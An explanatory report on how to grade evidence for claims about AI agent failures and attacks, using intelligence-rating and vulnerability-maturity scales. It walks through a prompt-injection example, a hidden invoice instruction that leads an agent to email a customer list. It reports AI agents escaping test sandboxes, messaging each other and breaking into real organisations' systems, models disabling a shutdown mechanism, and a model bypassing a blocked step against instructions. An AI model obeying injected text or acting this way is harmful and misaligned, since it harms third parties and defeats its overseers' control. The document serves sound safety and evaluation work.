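# Grading the strength of evidence for claimed AI agent failures and attacks

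## What is being graded: claims about AI agents and the kinds of evidence for them

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, to take actions over many steps and complete a task. Reports that agents misbehave, or that outsiders can make them act against their users, come from customers, researchers, security firms and the agents' developers. The evidence for these reports ranges from one screenshot to experiments with thousands of runs. Grading the evidence means judging how well it supports a particular claim.

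Researchers disagree about where a chatbot ends and an agent begins. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, required four properties of every entry instead of settling on a definition. Each product had to work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, act directly on its surroundings, and handle tasks that were not fully specified. In practice, a product had to make at least three tool calls (uses of an outside program) on its own and have permission to change things on a computer.

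That permission makes agent failures a separate subject. A chatbot's bad advice about a database does harm only if a person follows it, whereas an agent can delete the database directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, likewise describes agent failures as riskier because people have fewer chances to step in.

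### Failures, attacks and prompt injection

A failure mode is a recurring way in which an agent acts against its user's or operator's intention. Some failures happen without an attacker, such as when the agent edits the wrong file or reports that a program works without having tested it. In an attack, a person causes the failure on purpose. Anyone who claims that an attack works has to specify what the attacker knew and could access. For a failure without an attacker, they have to specify what ordinary work the agent was doing.

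Tests built for attacks can entirely miss failures that occur without an attacker. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 public disclosures, 92 of which are failures with no adversary. It also examines InjecAgent, a test suite of 1,054 cases, and finds an attacker's instruction in every case, so an agent could pass the whole suite and still delete files unprompted.

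In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads, so that the agent will follow them. Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to read the week's invoices and enter the totals in a spreadsheet. One invoice contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to email the firm's customer list to an outside address. If the agent sends the list, the attack has worked, even though the attacker never accessed the firm's computers directly.

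Prompt injection works because nothing inside a language model enforces a boundary between instructions and data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the model receives the user's request and the untrusted document as one run of text and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by making the database treat all such input as data. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equivalent remedy, and advises developers to limit what an agent can do if an injection succeeds.

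The mechanism alone already gives good support to the general claim that agents are vulnerable to prompt injection. The claims that need grading are usually more specific, covering which product is vulnerable, how often attacks succeed, against what defences, and with what result.

### Kinds of evidence

Seven kinds of evidence turn up in claims about agents.

- A user anecdote is one person's account of what an agent did, often with a screenshot. The earlier instructions and the agent's settings are usually missing.
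- A transcript or log records the instructions, the agent's outputs and its tool calls. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, urge developers to keep such records for investigators, since public incident databases rely on voluntary reports and rarely contain them.
- In a laboratory demonstration, researchers build an artificial environment and show the agent failing in it.
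- In a red-team test on a live product, testers play the attacker against a system that customers actually use. The defences are real and the attacker is not.
- A developer disclosure is a company's account of an incident or test involving its own product. The company holds the best records and also has a stake in how they look.
- In a third-party investigation, outsiders examine the records with the developer's cooperation or under some legal power. Anthropic, for instance, brought in the evaluation organisation METR in 2026 to look into cybersecurity incidents involving Anthropic's own models.
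- Observed exploitation is the use of an attack by a real attacker against a real target, whether or not it succeeded.

Realized harm, a consequence that a real person or organization suffered, is separate from all seven, since an attacker in the field may fail. A successful test on a live product counts only as demonstrated, meaning that researchers or testers showed that the attack works but there is no evidence that it harmed anyone. Kumar and colleagues apply this rule throughout their registry. They also require every record to quote a source verbatim, and note that a quotation proves only that the source made the claim.

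The strength of a piece of evidence depends on the claim it has to support, so the list is not a ranking from weak to strong. A complete log of one session can settle whether an agent deleted a particular table last Tuesday, which an experiment with 10,000 runs cannot do. The experiment can be used to estimate how often deletion happens under test conditions, and a single session's log is nearly useless for that.

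### Six claims in one sentence

Headlines tend to combine several claims. For example, the invented headline "agents delete databases to hide their mistakes" could mean any of six things.

| Kind of claim | The sentence written out |
|---|---|
| It happened once | On a certain day, an agent made an error and then deleted a database. |
| The agent can do it | An agent with the right access is able to delete a database and so conceal an error. |
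| The agent tends to do it | After an error, agents in ordinary use take this course without anyone pushing them. |
| It happens at a certain rate | Agents do this in a stated share of the sessions in which they could. |
| It happened for a stated reason | The agent deleted the database in order to conceal the error. |
| It caused harm | A real organization lost data, money or time as a result. |

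One authentic record is enough to establish the single event. It should show the deletion command, the database's state before and after, and some sign that the command came from the agent's session and not from a colleague or a scheduled script. The review instructions in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) recommend "modified the wrong file" over "failed to understand the task", because the record shows only the first. Similarly, the log supports "the agent deleted the database eleven minutes after a failed update", but a claim that the agent was hiding something needs more evidence.

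Capability, what an agent can do when pushed, is also fairly easy to establish. Testers can give the agent access to a dummy database, tell it to delete the contents and cover its tracks, and watch whether it does. One success shows that this version of the agent can do it with those permissions. A failure is weaker evidence that it can't, since better instructions or another attempt might have worked.

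Propensity is what the agent tends to do in ordinary use, which can differ from what it is capable of doing. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique of research into whether AI systems covertly pursue goals of their own, gives the example of shutdown. A system may take steps to avoid shutdown without being able to prevent it, or may be able to prevent it on request but never try otherwise. Propensity also can't be inferred from capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) found the two largely unrelated, so more capable models were not inherently safer under pressure.

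Evidence that agents tend to delete databases must therefore come from tasks that resemble normal work, where nobody asks for a deletion and the agent has honest alternatives. It also needs a comparison with sessions where the agent made no error. If agents delete databases just as often in those sessions, their mistakes do not explain the deletions. The 1970s research on ape language that gives *Lessons from a Chimp* its title showed that striking examples cannot replace such a comparison. Observers collected impressive signs, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" at a swan. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted every exchange with his own chimpanzee, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly cueing its answers.

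Propensity evidence also has a practical limit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that an agent's behaviour depends on its working conditions, so results become outdated when those conditions change. A deployer who cannot predict the conditions has to plan for what the agent is capable of doing.

A rate needs a denominator, which is the number of runs, users or deployments in which the event could have happened. Suppose a company finds three such deletions in 10,000 sessions, all of them among the 500 sessions in which the agent had made an error. The rate is 0.03% of all sessions, or 0.6% of the sessions with an error. Both figures are correct, so a rate reported without its denominator is nearly meaningless.

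How the event is defined can change the figure just as much. Summerfield and colleagues criticise a study of agents cheating at chess because its definition of a "hack" included unexpected moves that may just have been bad ones. The number of attempts also matters. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a report from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers an agent running a model from October 2024. The average attack success rate across five malicious tasks was 57% when the testers tried each attack once and 80% when they tried each one 25 times.

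The stated reason, "to hide", is the hardest part of the sentence to support. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows why with a thought experiment. A program flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and a second to decide whether to admit to the trade. In a quarter of runs, it trades and conceals the trade. Those runs would look like deception to anyone reading them, but the concealment came from a coin flip, not from its expected effect on the reader. A deletion after an error might likewise be a clumsy attempt to start afresh, or the result of misreading an instruction to reset.

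Such innocent explanations are common. The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* distinguishes misalignment, in which a system knowingly violates the user's intent, from a mistake, in which it causes harm without realizing. It lists ten alarming findings for which investigators later found benign explanations. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. The behaviour disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths.

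Asking the agent afterwards does not help much. Shkolnikov describes a model told to choose a secret number and reply only "DONE". When asked later for the number, it answers 7. But repeating the game with all randomness switched off until that final answer can produce different numbers from an identical starting state, so the model cannot have settled on one beforehand. An agent's confession that it "panicked and covered it up" may likewise be a story it made up when asked.

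Better evidence comes from rerunning the session with one thing changed. Investigators could remove the error, or tell the agent that a separate log will preserve it whatever happens to the database. If deletions become rare when they no longer conceal anything, that supports the claim that the agent was hiding the error. *Model Incrimination*, the research paper behind the warning-shot essay, uses agreement between independent experiments as its standard because nobody can observe the true cause directly. In one case, Kimi K2 Thinking bypassed a blocked step in a coding task, against its instructions, in 13% of runs. It did so less often when the researchers reduced the work that the honest route required. They also let the model choose how broadly its work would be reviewed. A narrow review would miss a workaround, but the model was no more likely to choose one in runs where it had used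 a workaround than in runs where it had fixed all the errors. The researchers concluded that the model had a real disposition to avoid effort, found no substantial evidence that it was knowingly defying the user, and added that they could easily be wrong. Such reruns depend on somebody having saved the full transcript and a copy of the files.

The evidence often supports a more modest claim. *AgentDecept* (2026) defines behavioral deception as a statement that materially misleads the user about the task, the agent's actions or their outcome. Under this definition, the statement is judged against the record, without any claim about intent. A log that shows a deletion and then a message telling the user that the database is intact is enough to establish behavioral deception. A plain error or silence alone does not qualify.

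The evidence for harm is mostly in the victim's own records of what backups existed, how long recovery took, and which customers lost service, rather than in the agent's log. A confirmed deletion does very little harm if the company restores everything within ten minutes. Conversely, a ruinous loss can be thoroughly documented even if the claim about hiding a mistake is false.

### Severity and strength of evidence

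Severity is how bad the event would be if the claim were true. Strength of evidence is how well the evidence supports the claim. A claim can describe a severe event and have only weak evidence behind it, so neither can be inferred from the other.

Single scores obscure differences in severity. The five tasks behind CAISI's 57% ranged from sending a harmless email to copying and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom. CAISI warns against dismissing the theft of large amounts of data just because attempts at it seldom succeeded. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) makes a similar point about tests that record only whether an agent finished its task, since they count a minor syntax error and the deletion of a whole branch of a software project as one failure each.

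The gap between likelihood and severity is widest for loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues describe the likelihood as uncertain and the potential severity as extreme. They also say the outcome depends on the system's capability, its propensity, and a deployment that gives it the access and opportunity to do damage, so each of these needs its own evidence.

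### Gaps in the evidence and the lack of a common scale

Bengio and colleagues found that systematic evaluations of agents' reliability "are limited and lack standardisation". Some problems, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use, after pre-release testing has ended. It is unclear how far research on older kinds of software agent applies to agents built on language models. Evidence on failures that arise when several agents interact was also limited. Their review covers work published before December 2025, and much of the research on telling mistakes from misalignment is newer.

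Developers publish little information about the safety of their agents. Staufer and colleagues looked for public safety information on the 30 products they studied and found none for 135 of 240 entries. Only four products had safety evaluations of the agent itself, as distinct from the underlying model.

There is no single standard for grading claims about agents, and new scales keep appearing for related purposes. *AgentStripes* (2026) grades how well established an agent's safeguards and other features are, with one level for documentation, a higher one for code or configuration, and further levels for actual runs. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) proposes a scale for scientific findings made with AI, which sets out the wording allowed and the evidence required for each type of claim. Levels on one scale cannot be converted into levels on the other.

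The more developed tools for grading evidence come from three older fields. Medicine has methods for rating a whole body of studies, including how directly the studies apply to the patients in question. Software security distinguishes flaws that exist from flaws that attackers are using, and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, uses a version of that distinction. Intelligence analysts, who can seldom check their sources, use the Admiralty Code to grade a source and its report separately.

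## Rating the source and the report separately

The Admiralty Code attaches a letter and a number to each piece of intelligence. The letter rates source reliability, or how far the source deserves trust. The number rates information credibility, or how likely the report is to be true, regardless of who made it. Britain's Naval Intelligence Division, part of the Admiralty, developed the code during the Second World War, according to *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025), and NATO later adopted it. The analyst who relies on a rating is often not the person who assigned it, so the analyst has to understand that person's judgment from the letter and number.

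The definitions below condense NATO's 2003 standard for intelligence reports, which Dragos copied out for a working group in *STANAG 2511*. A letter and a number on the same line are unrelated.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: tried and trusted | 1 | Confirmed by other sources: it certainly comes from a different source than the existing information |
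| B | Usually reliable: successful in the past, with some doubt in a particular case | 2 | Probably true: its independence is uncertain, but earlier reports make it likely enough |
| C | Fairly reliable: used occasionally, and deserves some confidence | 3 | Possibly true: too little confirmation, but no conflict with the target's known behaviour |
| D | Not usually reliable: unreliable more often than not | 4 | Doubtful: tends to conflict with earlier reports or known behaviour |
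| E | Unreliable: its record deserves no confidence | 5 | Improbable: contradicts earlier reports, or conflicts markedly with known behaviour |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged: never used before | 6 | Truth cannot be judged: there is no known behaviour to compare it with |

F and 6 mark a lack of information, not the lowest grades. A source gets an F when it has no record, like a stranger who posts a first complaint about a coding agent, and an E when its record is bad. A claim gets a 6 when it is so new that nothing earlier bears on it, and NATO allows a 6 only when no other number fits.

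For AI agents, the "known behaviour" in the right-hand column goes out of date quickly, because a developer may replace the model behind a product every few months. A report that conflicts with last year's tests might be false, or the product might have changed since then. A rater who applied the definitions mechanically would give the report a 4 or 5. It makes more sense to compare it only with evidence about the same model in similar conditions, and to give it a 6 if there is no such evidence.

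NATO requires raters to judge the letter and the number independently, so one report from a usually reliable source can be rated B2 and the next B6. The rule is meant to stop analysts from counting the source's reputation twice. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and the source's good record multiplies those odds by four, making the claim 80% likely. If the rater has no other evidence but writes "2" because the source is good, an analyst who treats the B and the 2 as separate reasons for belief will multiply by four twice and arrive at 94%.

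### How the code has performed in tests

In practice, raters use very few of the 36 combinations. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) summarises a 1968 study by Baker, McKendry and Mace of reports from a US Army field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports were rated. The letter and number matched (A1, B2, C3 and so on) in 87% of the ratings, and 74% of all ratings were B2.

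Some clustering would be expected even from careful raters, since good sources mostly send true reports. But if three in four ratings are B2, the code hardly helps a reader tell one report from another. A follow-up study gives more direct evidence of a problem. Officers on an intelligence course rated reports for which the school had an official answer, and they differed from it about 15% of the time on the letter and 49% of the time on the number. Ringel, Baker and colleagues (1969) reported in *Human Factors Research in Command Information Processing Systems* that flow charts made rating neither faster nor more accurate, and concluded that intelligence staff did not have time for the scheme.

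Samet had 37 army captains near the end of an intelligence course do the same exercises twice, two weeks apart. In one exercise, they had a report that the enemy would attack camp X and another that it would attack camp Y, and had to pick the likelier target from the ratings alone. One report always had the better letter, which rates the source, and the other had the better number, which rates the information. The captains favored the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second.

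They also estimated the probability that a report with each rating was true. On average they gave 75% to an E1, which is confirmed information from an unreliable source, and only 38% to an A5, which is improbable information from a completely reliable one. When Samet asked them to guess a missing number from the letter, or a missing letter from the number, only ten of the 37 answered as if the two were independent. Samet thought it reasonable to treat them as related, as the majority did. If nothing else is known about a report, the source's record is the best guide to whether it is true.

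The captains disagreed widely about what the grades meant. One captain took "fairly reliable" to mean a 40% chance of truth and another took it to mean 80%, and "possibly true" had the same spread. They agreed much more on how to rank the ratings, with an average correlation of 0.89 between two captains' rankings, where 1 would be an identical order.

It is less clear whether each reader is consistent from one report to the next. Kelly and colleagues credit Samet with finding that a third of the captains' interpretations were ambiguous or inconsistent, meaning that a captain's choice between two reports did not fit the probabilities he had given them. That figure does not appear in Samet's 1975 report, which describes each captain's numerical interpretations as relatively consistent.

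In *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy* (2023), Mandel, Irwin and colleagues tested whether conflicting grades make readers less consistent. Across two experiments, 57 participants judged the accuracy of information with various ratings, some of which came up twice. Their first and second answers agreed less when the letter and number conflicted, as in A5 or E1, than when they matched, as in A1 or E5.

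Kelly and colleagues ran a larger test and did not find this pattern. They recruited 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts. Each person saw six ratings and gave 48 answers on 100-point sliders. The questions covered how accurate, informative and trustworthy such information would be and how likely the person was to use it, and most came up twice. In both groups, answers were most stable for ratings that conflicted moderately, such as A3. The analysts' answers were least stable for ratings that matched.

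Kelly and colleagues traced the 2023 result to its scoring rule, which tended to give lower error scores to pairs of answers near either end of the scale. People give such answers for matching ratings such as A1 and E5. When the researchers rescored the 2023 data with a new rule, the advantage for matching ratings disappeared there too. However, the new rule mildly penalises extreme answers, which may partly explain why matching ratings did poorly. A fairer comparison is between C3, a matching rating that gets answers near the middle of the scale, and the mismatched ratings A5 and E1. In the 2023 data, C3 was significantly more stable than E1 but not than A5, so it is still unclear whether matching ratings have an advantage.

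Readers trust a report more when either the letter or the number in its rating improves, and they largely agree on which ratings are better. However, people attach such different probabilities to a B2 that the studies do not support treating it as any particular one. The experiments also did not compare ratings with what later turned out to be true, so they cannot establish that B2 reports are right more often than C3 reports.

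Samet suggested replacing the code with a single number for the probability that a report is true, based on everything known, including the source's record. Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, argue that fixed rating schemes mask subjective judgment instead of guiding it, and would prefer flexible guidelines suited to the context. For claims about AI agents, a sensible compromise is to keep separate grades for the source and the report and write a sentence of reasons next to each, so that a reader who disagrees can see where.

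### Who reports on AI agents

NATO defines the letters almost entirely by a source's past record. Many sources on AI agents have a short record or none, so a rater also has to consider what the source could observe and what it stands to gain. The table gives starting points for the main kinds of source.

| Source | Access | Record to check | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full logs, instructions and model versions | Whether earlier disclosures needed correction | Sales and reputation, and sometimes a wish to appear candid |
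| Affected company | Its own systems and losses, rarely the agent's logs | Earlier incident notices | Reassuring customers and placing the blame elsewhere |
| Security vendor | Its own tests and its customers' systems | Whether others reproduced its findings | Selling protection against the threat |
| Academic group | Its own experiments, usually on publicly available models | Replications and released data | Publication, which rewards striking results |
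| Government tester | Sometimes unreleased models | Published methods and repeated tests | Keeping the access that developers grant |
| Journalist | People and documents, seldom logs | Corrections, and how earlier stories held up | Being first, and attracting readers |
| Anonymous user | One session | Usually none, hence F | Unknown |

A source's interests can make a report more credible as well as less. A developer has little reason to invent a break-in by its own agent, so its admission of one deserves more belief than its assurance that no customer was harmed. Both claims may appear in the same press release and get the same letter for the source's reliability, but the admission should get a better number for the report's credibility.

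One letter probably can't cover a whole organization. Suppose a security vendor has published 40 reports of flaws in agents and ten estimates of how many companies attackers have hit. Other researchers reproduced 38 of the flaws, but only three of the estimates held up. The vendor was right 41 times out of 50, or 82%, which suggests a rating of "usually reliable". Its next flaw report deserves more trust than that rating implies, while its next estimate deserves a D.

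Samet suggested keeping separate reliability ratings for different categories of information from the same frequently used source. For a developer, those categories might be what its agent did, why the agent did it, and what harm followed. Logs are good evidence of what the agent did but poor evidence of why, and the evidence of harm is often in records that another company holds. A technical report that engineers wrote over several weeks should also be treated as a different source from a spokesperson's comment on the first day. A rater who has no tally of checked claims in the relevant category should write F or state that the letter is a guess.

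### Two incidents from 2026

The grades can vary widely within one story, as they do in two cases where AI agents entered other organizations' systems during testing. In *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, Raftari (2026) reconstructs both cases from public statements and reports.

In the first, OpenAI's agents compromised part of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could carry out cyberattacks, with the usual safeguards off, in a test environment meant to be isolated. In May, agents in separate test runs began leaving messages for one another in a shared software store, and some used a flaw in it to reach the internet. Monitoring picked up suspicious scanning on June 27, but the evaluation continued. Between July 10 and 13, agents used publicly exposed passwords or keys, along with weaknesses in Hugging Face's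 infrastructure, to get into the production systems that serve real users.

OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its side on July 19, connected it with Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its involvement on July 21. It published a technical report in August. Hugging Face published its own disclosure and a technical timeline of how it detected and contained the intrusion.

In the second case, the testing firm Irregular ran cybersecurity evaluations of Google's Gemini in May 2026, in an environment that was supposed to be closed but had a working internet connection. Gemini entered protected systems at three real organizations. It guessed a password at one and used credentials it found in public repositories at the other two. One of the organizations shared its name with a fictional target in the test.

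The public learned of this in September, when Reuters and The Guardian published statements from Google and Irregular. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, confirmed the three intrusions and said that Gemini had believed the websites were within the scope of the test. Google also said that the model stopped in all three cases and that the organizations had been notified. Google did not disclose the intrusions at first because it judged that the organizations had suffered no damage. Google had published no technical report for Raftari to use, and the available sources did not identify the organizations, the model version or the data that Gemini accessed.

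The grades below are one defensible reading, with Google and OpenAI rated only as sources on what their own agents do in tests.

| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | C1 | The company responsible and the victim both reported it, each with records of its own |
| The agents ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories | C2 | The figures are from OpenAI's report; they are detailed, damaging to OpenAI and consistent with the confirmed break-in |
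| The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products | C3 | It conflicts with nothing known, but it favours OpenAI and lacks outside confirmation |
| Gemini entered the systems of three real organizations | F2 | Google admitted it against its own interest, and similar incidents had already come to light |
| Gemini stopped in all three cases | F3 | Another developer had reported a model that stopped on recognising a real target, but Google has published no logs |
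| The three organizations suffered no damage | F6 | Without their names or an account of the data, there is nothing to compare the statement with |

OpenAI gets a C because it had published several incident accounts by the end of August, including one of an event that the victim also described. This short track record gives some basis for confidence. Google gets an F because Reuters described this as the first known breakout by its AI, so there was no earlier report of the kind to judge it by. The F means only that Google's accounts of such incidents are untested, and is not a judgment of its security team, which could be excellent.

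The C1 rating needs a qualification because OpenAI and Hugging Face worked together on the response, which makes their reports less independent than those of two unconnected organizations. It is still hard to see how both could be wrong about whether the break-in happened. The two news outlets provide less corroboration for the Gemini claims because both quote Google, so the letter has to rate Google, the source of the statement, rather than the outlets.

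The table omits Adkins's remark about what Gemini believed because the remark gives a reason for the model's behaviour, and logs alone can rarely establish reasons.

### Evidence levels and source laundering

Raftari applies a simpler three-level scheme to each important claim. Level A is primary evidence that a reader can attribute to a party to the incident, a regulator, a standards body or a technical report. Level B is reputable secondary reporting that makes clear where the claim came from. Level C covers unverified synthesis, inference, and wording found only in an AI-generated answer. Raftari relies on Level A evidence when it is available and uses Level C claims only to raise questions, never to establish facts.

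These levels are quicker to assign than Admiralty ratings, because they depend mainly on how a claim reached the reader. They are also blind to some of what the Admiralty Code picks up. OpenAI's admission of the break-in and its assurance about customer data are both Level A, since OpenAI made both statements itself. Google's admission is only Level B, although it costs Google something and the assurance costs OpenAI nothing. (Raftari's A, B and C have no relation to the Admiralty letters, so a grade should always name its scale.)

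Siddik (2026) also reviews these events, in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, but treats company disclosures more warily. Siddik marks factual claims from the OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosures as preliminary unless they have been independently corroborated, because organizations involved in the investigation issued them. Siddik adds that the mark describes the status of the evidence and does not mean that a claim is implausible. The same disclosures therefore rank at the top of Raftari's scale, while Siddik treats them with caution. These ratings are compatible, and a reader needs both, because Raftari rates how close the source was to the event and Siddik rates whether anyone else has checked the claim.

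Raftari also warns of "source laundering", in which a claim gains credibility from a source that never supported it. An AI-generated answer may put a publisher's name beside a paragraph without showing which sentence the publisher's article supports. Readers then take the whole paragraph as verified.

Raftari's example is an AI-generated search summary of the OpenAI incident. It got the broad outline right, including the internal test, the unintended internet access and the compromise of Hugging Face. But it said the agents had "escaped virtual containment", which merged several failures into one, and had "acted independently", which hid the role of shared infrastructure and repeated test runs. It also gave exact totals, government reactions and names of laws that Raftari would not accept without a source for each.

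Laundering makes two-part grades especially unreliable. If the summary names a respected newspaper, a hurried rater may give every sentence the newspaper's B, including sentences that came only from the language model. Since raters tend to match the number to the letter, an unsupported detail can easily end up as a B2. Raftari recommends tracing each claim separately to a stable, dated page and keeping observed facts apart from interpretation. A detail that cannot be traced this way keeps the grade of the summary it came from, however reliable the publication cited for it.

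## From feasible to exploited: how far an attack has been shown to work

An accurate report of an attack may not establish whether anyone has used the attack outside a laboratory. Security specialists therefore grade how far an attack has been shown to work separately from the report's accuracy, on scales that run from attacks that have worked in research to attacks that criminals are using.

ATLAS, the public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has had such a scale since September 2025. It applies to techniques, which are general methods such as planting false information in an agent's memory. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels of "technique maturity":

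- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: the technique has been effective in a red-team exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- Realized: a threat actor has used the technique in a real-world incident.

Feasible and Demonstrated both cover attacks that only researchers or testers have carried out, but they differ in the target. For example, a technique is Feasible if a team hijacks a bare-bones agent that it wrote for the experiment, and Demonstrated if the team hijacks a working copy of a commercial email assistant. The definitions do not specify how realistic the system has to be, so raters could disagree about the cases in between.

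The release that introduced the levels also added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, most of them about agents, bringing the totals to 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. LatticeFlow AI's *MITRE / ATLAS* lists 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques in the later version 5.4.0. Neither set of totals is broken down by maturity, but *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new filter that lets users sort the catalogue by maturity level.

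### Scales for software flaws

The older scales for ordinary software grade one flaw at a time, usually one with a CVE number, which identifies a publicly known vulnerability in a particular product. A common middle grade is "proof of concept" (PoC), meaning code or steps that show how to exploit the flaw.

Three of these scales record whether exploitation has happened. Exploit Maturity is part of version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a method for deciding how urgently to fix a flaw, includes a value for exploitation. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a list of flaws that federal civilian agencies have to fix.

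| Scale | Nothing known | Exploit published | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 Exploit Maturity | Unreported: no known public exploit code, attempts or attack tools | Proof-of-Concept: public exploit code, but no known attempts or attack tools | Attacked: reported attempts, successful or not, or tools that make attacks easier |
| SSVC exploitation | None: no evidence of exploitation and no public PoC | Public PoC: a public PoC or a well-known method of exploitation | Active: shared, reliable evidence of use by real attackers |
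| KEV catalog | Not listed | Not listed | Listed: reliable evidence of attempted or successful exploitation |

The top grades differ more than they appear to. According to CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity*, a reference page from a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, a flaw counts as Attacked as soon as a toolkit for exploiting it exists, even if the toolkit is private and nobody has attacked the flaw.

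CVSS scores can also mislead because the system assumes the highest severity for threat metrics unless an analyst changes them, according to FIRST (2023), the association of incident response teams that owns CVSS. This is a cautious default for deciding what to repair, but it means that a high score may come with no evidence of attacks.

SSVC has a stricter top grade. An earlier version, preserved in CERT/CC's *Exploitation*, gave the middle grade to flaws that were widely rumoured to be exploited, or for which someone vouched for private evidence of exploitation but did not share it. The current version drops both criteria.

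CERT/CC lists types of flaw, including SQL injection, that raters could automatically mark as having a PoC because they have a "well-known method" of exploitation. Prompt injection is not on the list, but a rater could reasonably treat it the same way. Every agent that reads text from outsiders would then start at Public PoC, and the grade would not help distinguish between products.

To enter the KEV catalog, a flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of active exploitation and a clear remedy, such as a vendor's update. Under CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, active exploitation includes failed attempts and attacks on honeypots, which are decoy systems that defenders set up to attract attackers. It does not include scanning for vulnerable systems, security research or publishing a PoC.

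CISA defines active exploitation as the execution of malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. Prompt injection fits this definition awkwardly because the attacker may supply a sentence of plain English instead of code, and the agent that follows it uses permissions the owner granted.

### Forecasts, and the share of flaws ever exploited

Each day, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will observe exploitation of each CVE in the next 30 days. According to *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a white paper from the US standards agency NIST (Mell and Spring, 2025), its machine-learning model uses several thousand inputs, and a few security monitoring companies supply the training data from sensors on their customers' networks.

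The EPSS developers leave past exploitation out of the model's inputs because including it made the model better at spotting old attacks but worse at predicting new ones. A flaw that attackers are using today can therefore have a low EPSS score. The documentation says that users should let evidence of exploitation override the score.

Version 5 of EPSS came out in June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 CVEs. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a test of how well the model ranks exploited flaws above the rest. Version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data, on which random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model would score 1.

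Mell and Spring propose a companion measure, Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), for the probability that someone has already observed exploitation. It combines a flaw's old EPSS scores, taking one for each 30-day window since the flaw received its first score:

LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the EPSS score at the start of the first window, and so on. If the last window is shorter than 30 days, its score is reduced in proportion. For example, a flaw in a WordPress plugin had scores of 10%, 13% and 16% in three successive windows. The probability of no exploitation in any of the three is 0.90 × 0.87 × 0.84, or about 66%, which leaves a 34% chance of exploitation in at least one. Over all 20 windows that chance was 70%, although no single score was above 16%.

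The formula gives a lower bound because attackers tend to reuse a flaw that has worked for them, and EPSS does not account for that. Mell and Spring do not know LEV's margin of error, since testing it would take exploitation data that is not public. LEV also can't replace a list of confirmed cases. Even the full set of flaws with a LEV of 10% or more covered no more than 60% of CISA's catalog.

Estimates of the share of flaws that attackers have exploited depend heavily on what is counted.

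| Basis | Share |
|---|---|
| Flaws in CISA's catalog, out of all CVEs, December 2024 | 0.5% |
| LEV estimate for CVEs published since March 2023 | 1.5% |
| LEV estimate for CVEs published since February 2022 | 4.7% |
| LEV estimate for all CVEs, with many early scores missing | 14.6% |
| VulnCheck's newly exploited flaws, against CVEs published in the first half of 2026 | 1.4% |

An earlier study that Mell and Spring cite put the share at 5%. Empirical Security's more recent *Empirical Foundation* mentions more than 18,000 CVEs with observed exploitation, a little under 6% of the 318,000 that EPSS scores. CISA's share is lower partly because its catalog covers only flaws relevant to the US government and critical infrastructure.

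The 1.4% comes from *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), a report by VulnCheck, which sells information about exploits. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws in six months, many of them published in earlier years, so the figure is not the share of new flaws that attackers will eventually use. The percentage can also fall while attacks increase. Newly exploited flaws rose by 10% from the previous half-year, but published CVEs rose by 45%.

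On these figures, attackers are known to have exploited about one in 20 published flaws. Proof that a software flaw is exploitable is therefore weak evidence that attackers will exploit it. The ratio may not hold for attacks on agents, which often need no exploit code and can work on many products at once. VulnCheck counted 28 newly exploited flaws in AI products, including agents and workflow tools. But it describes such products as easy targets for remote code execution, a conventional attack in which an outsider runs commands on the machine.

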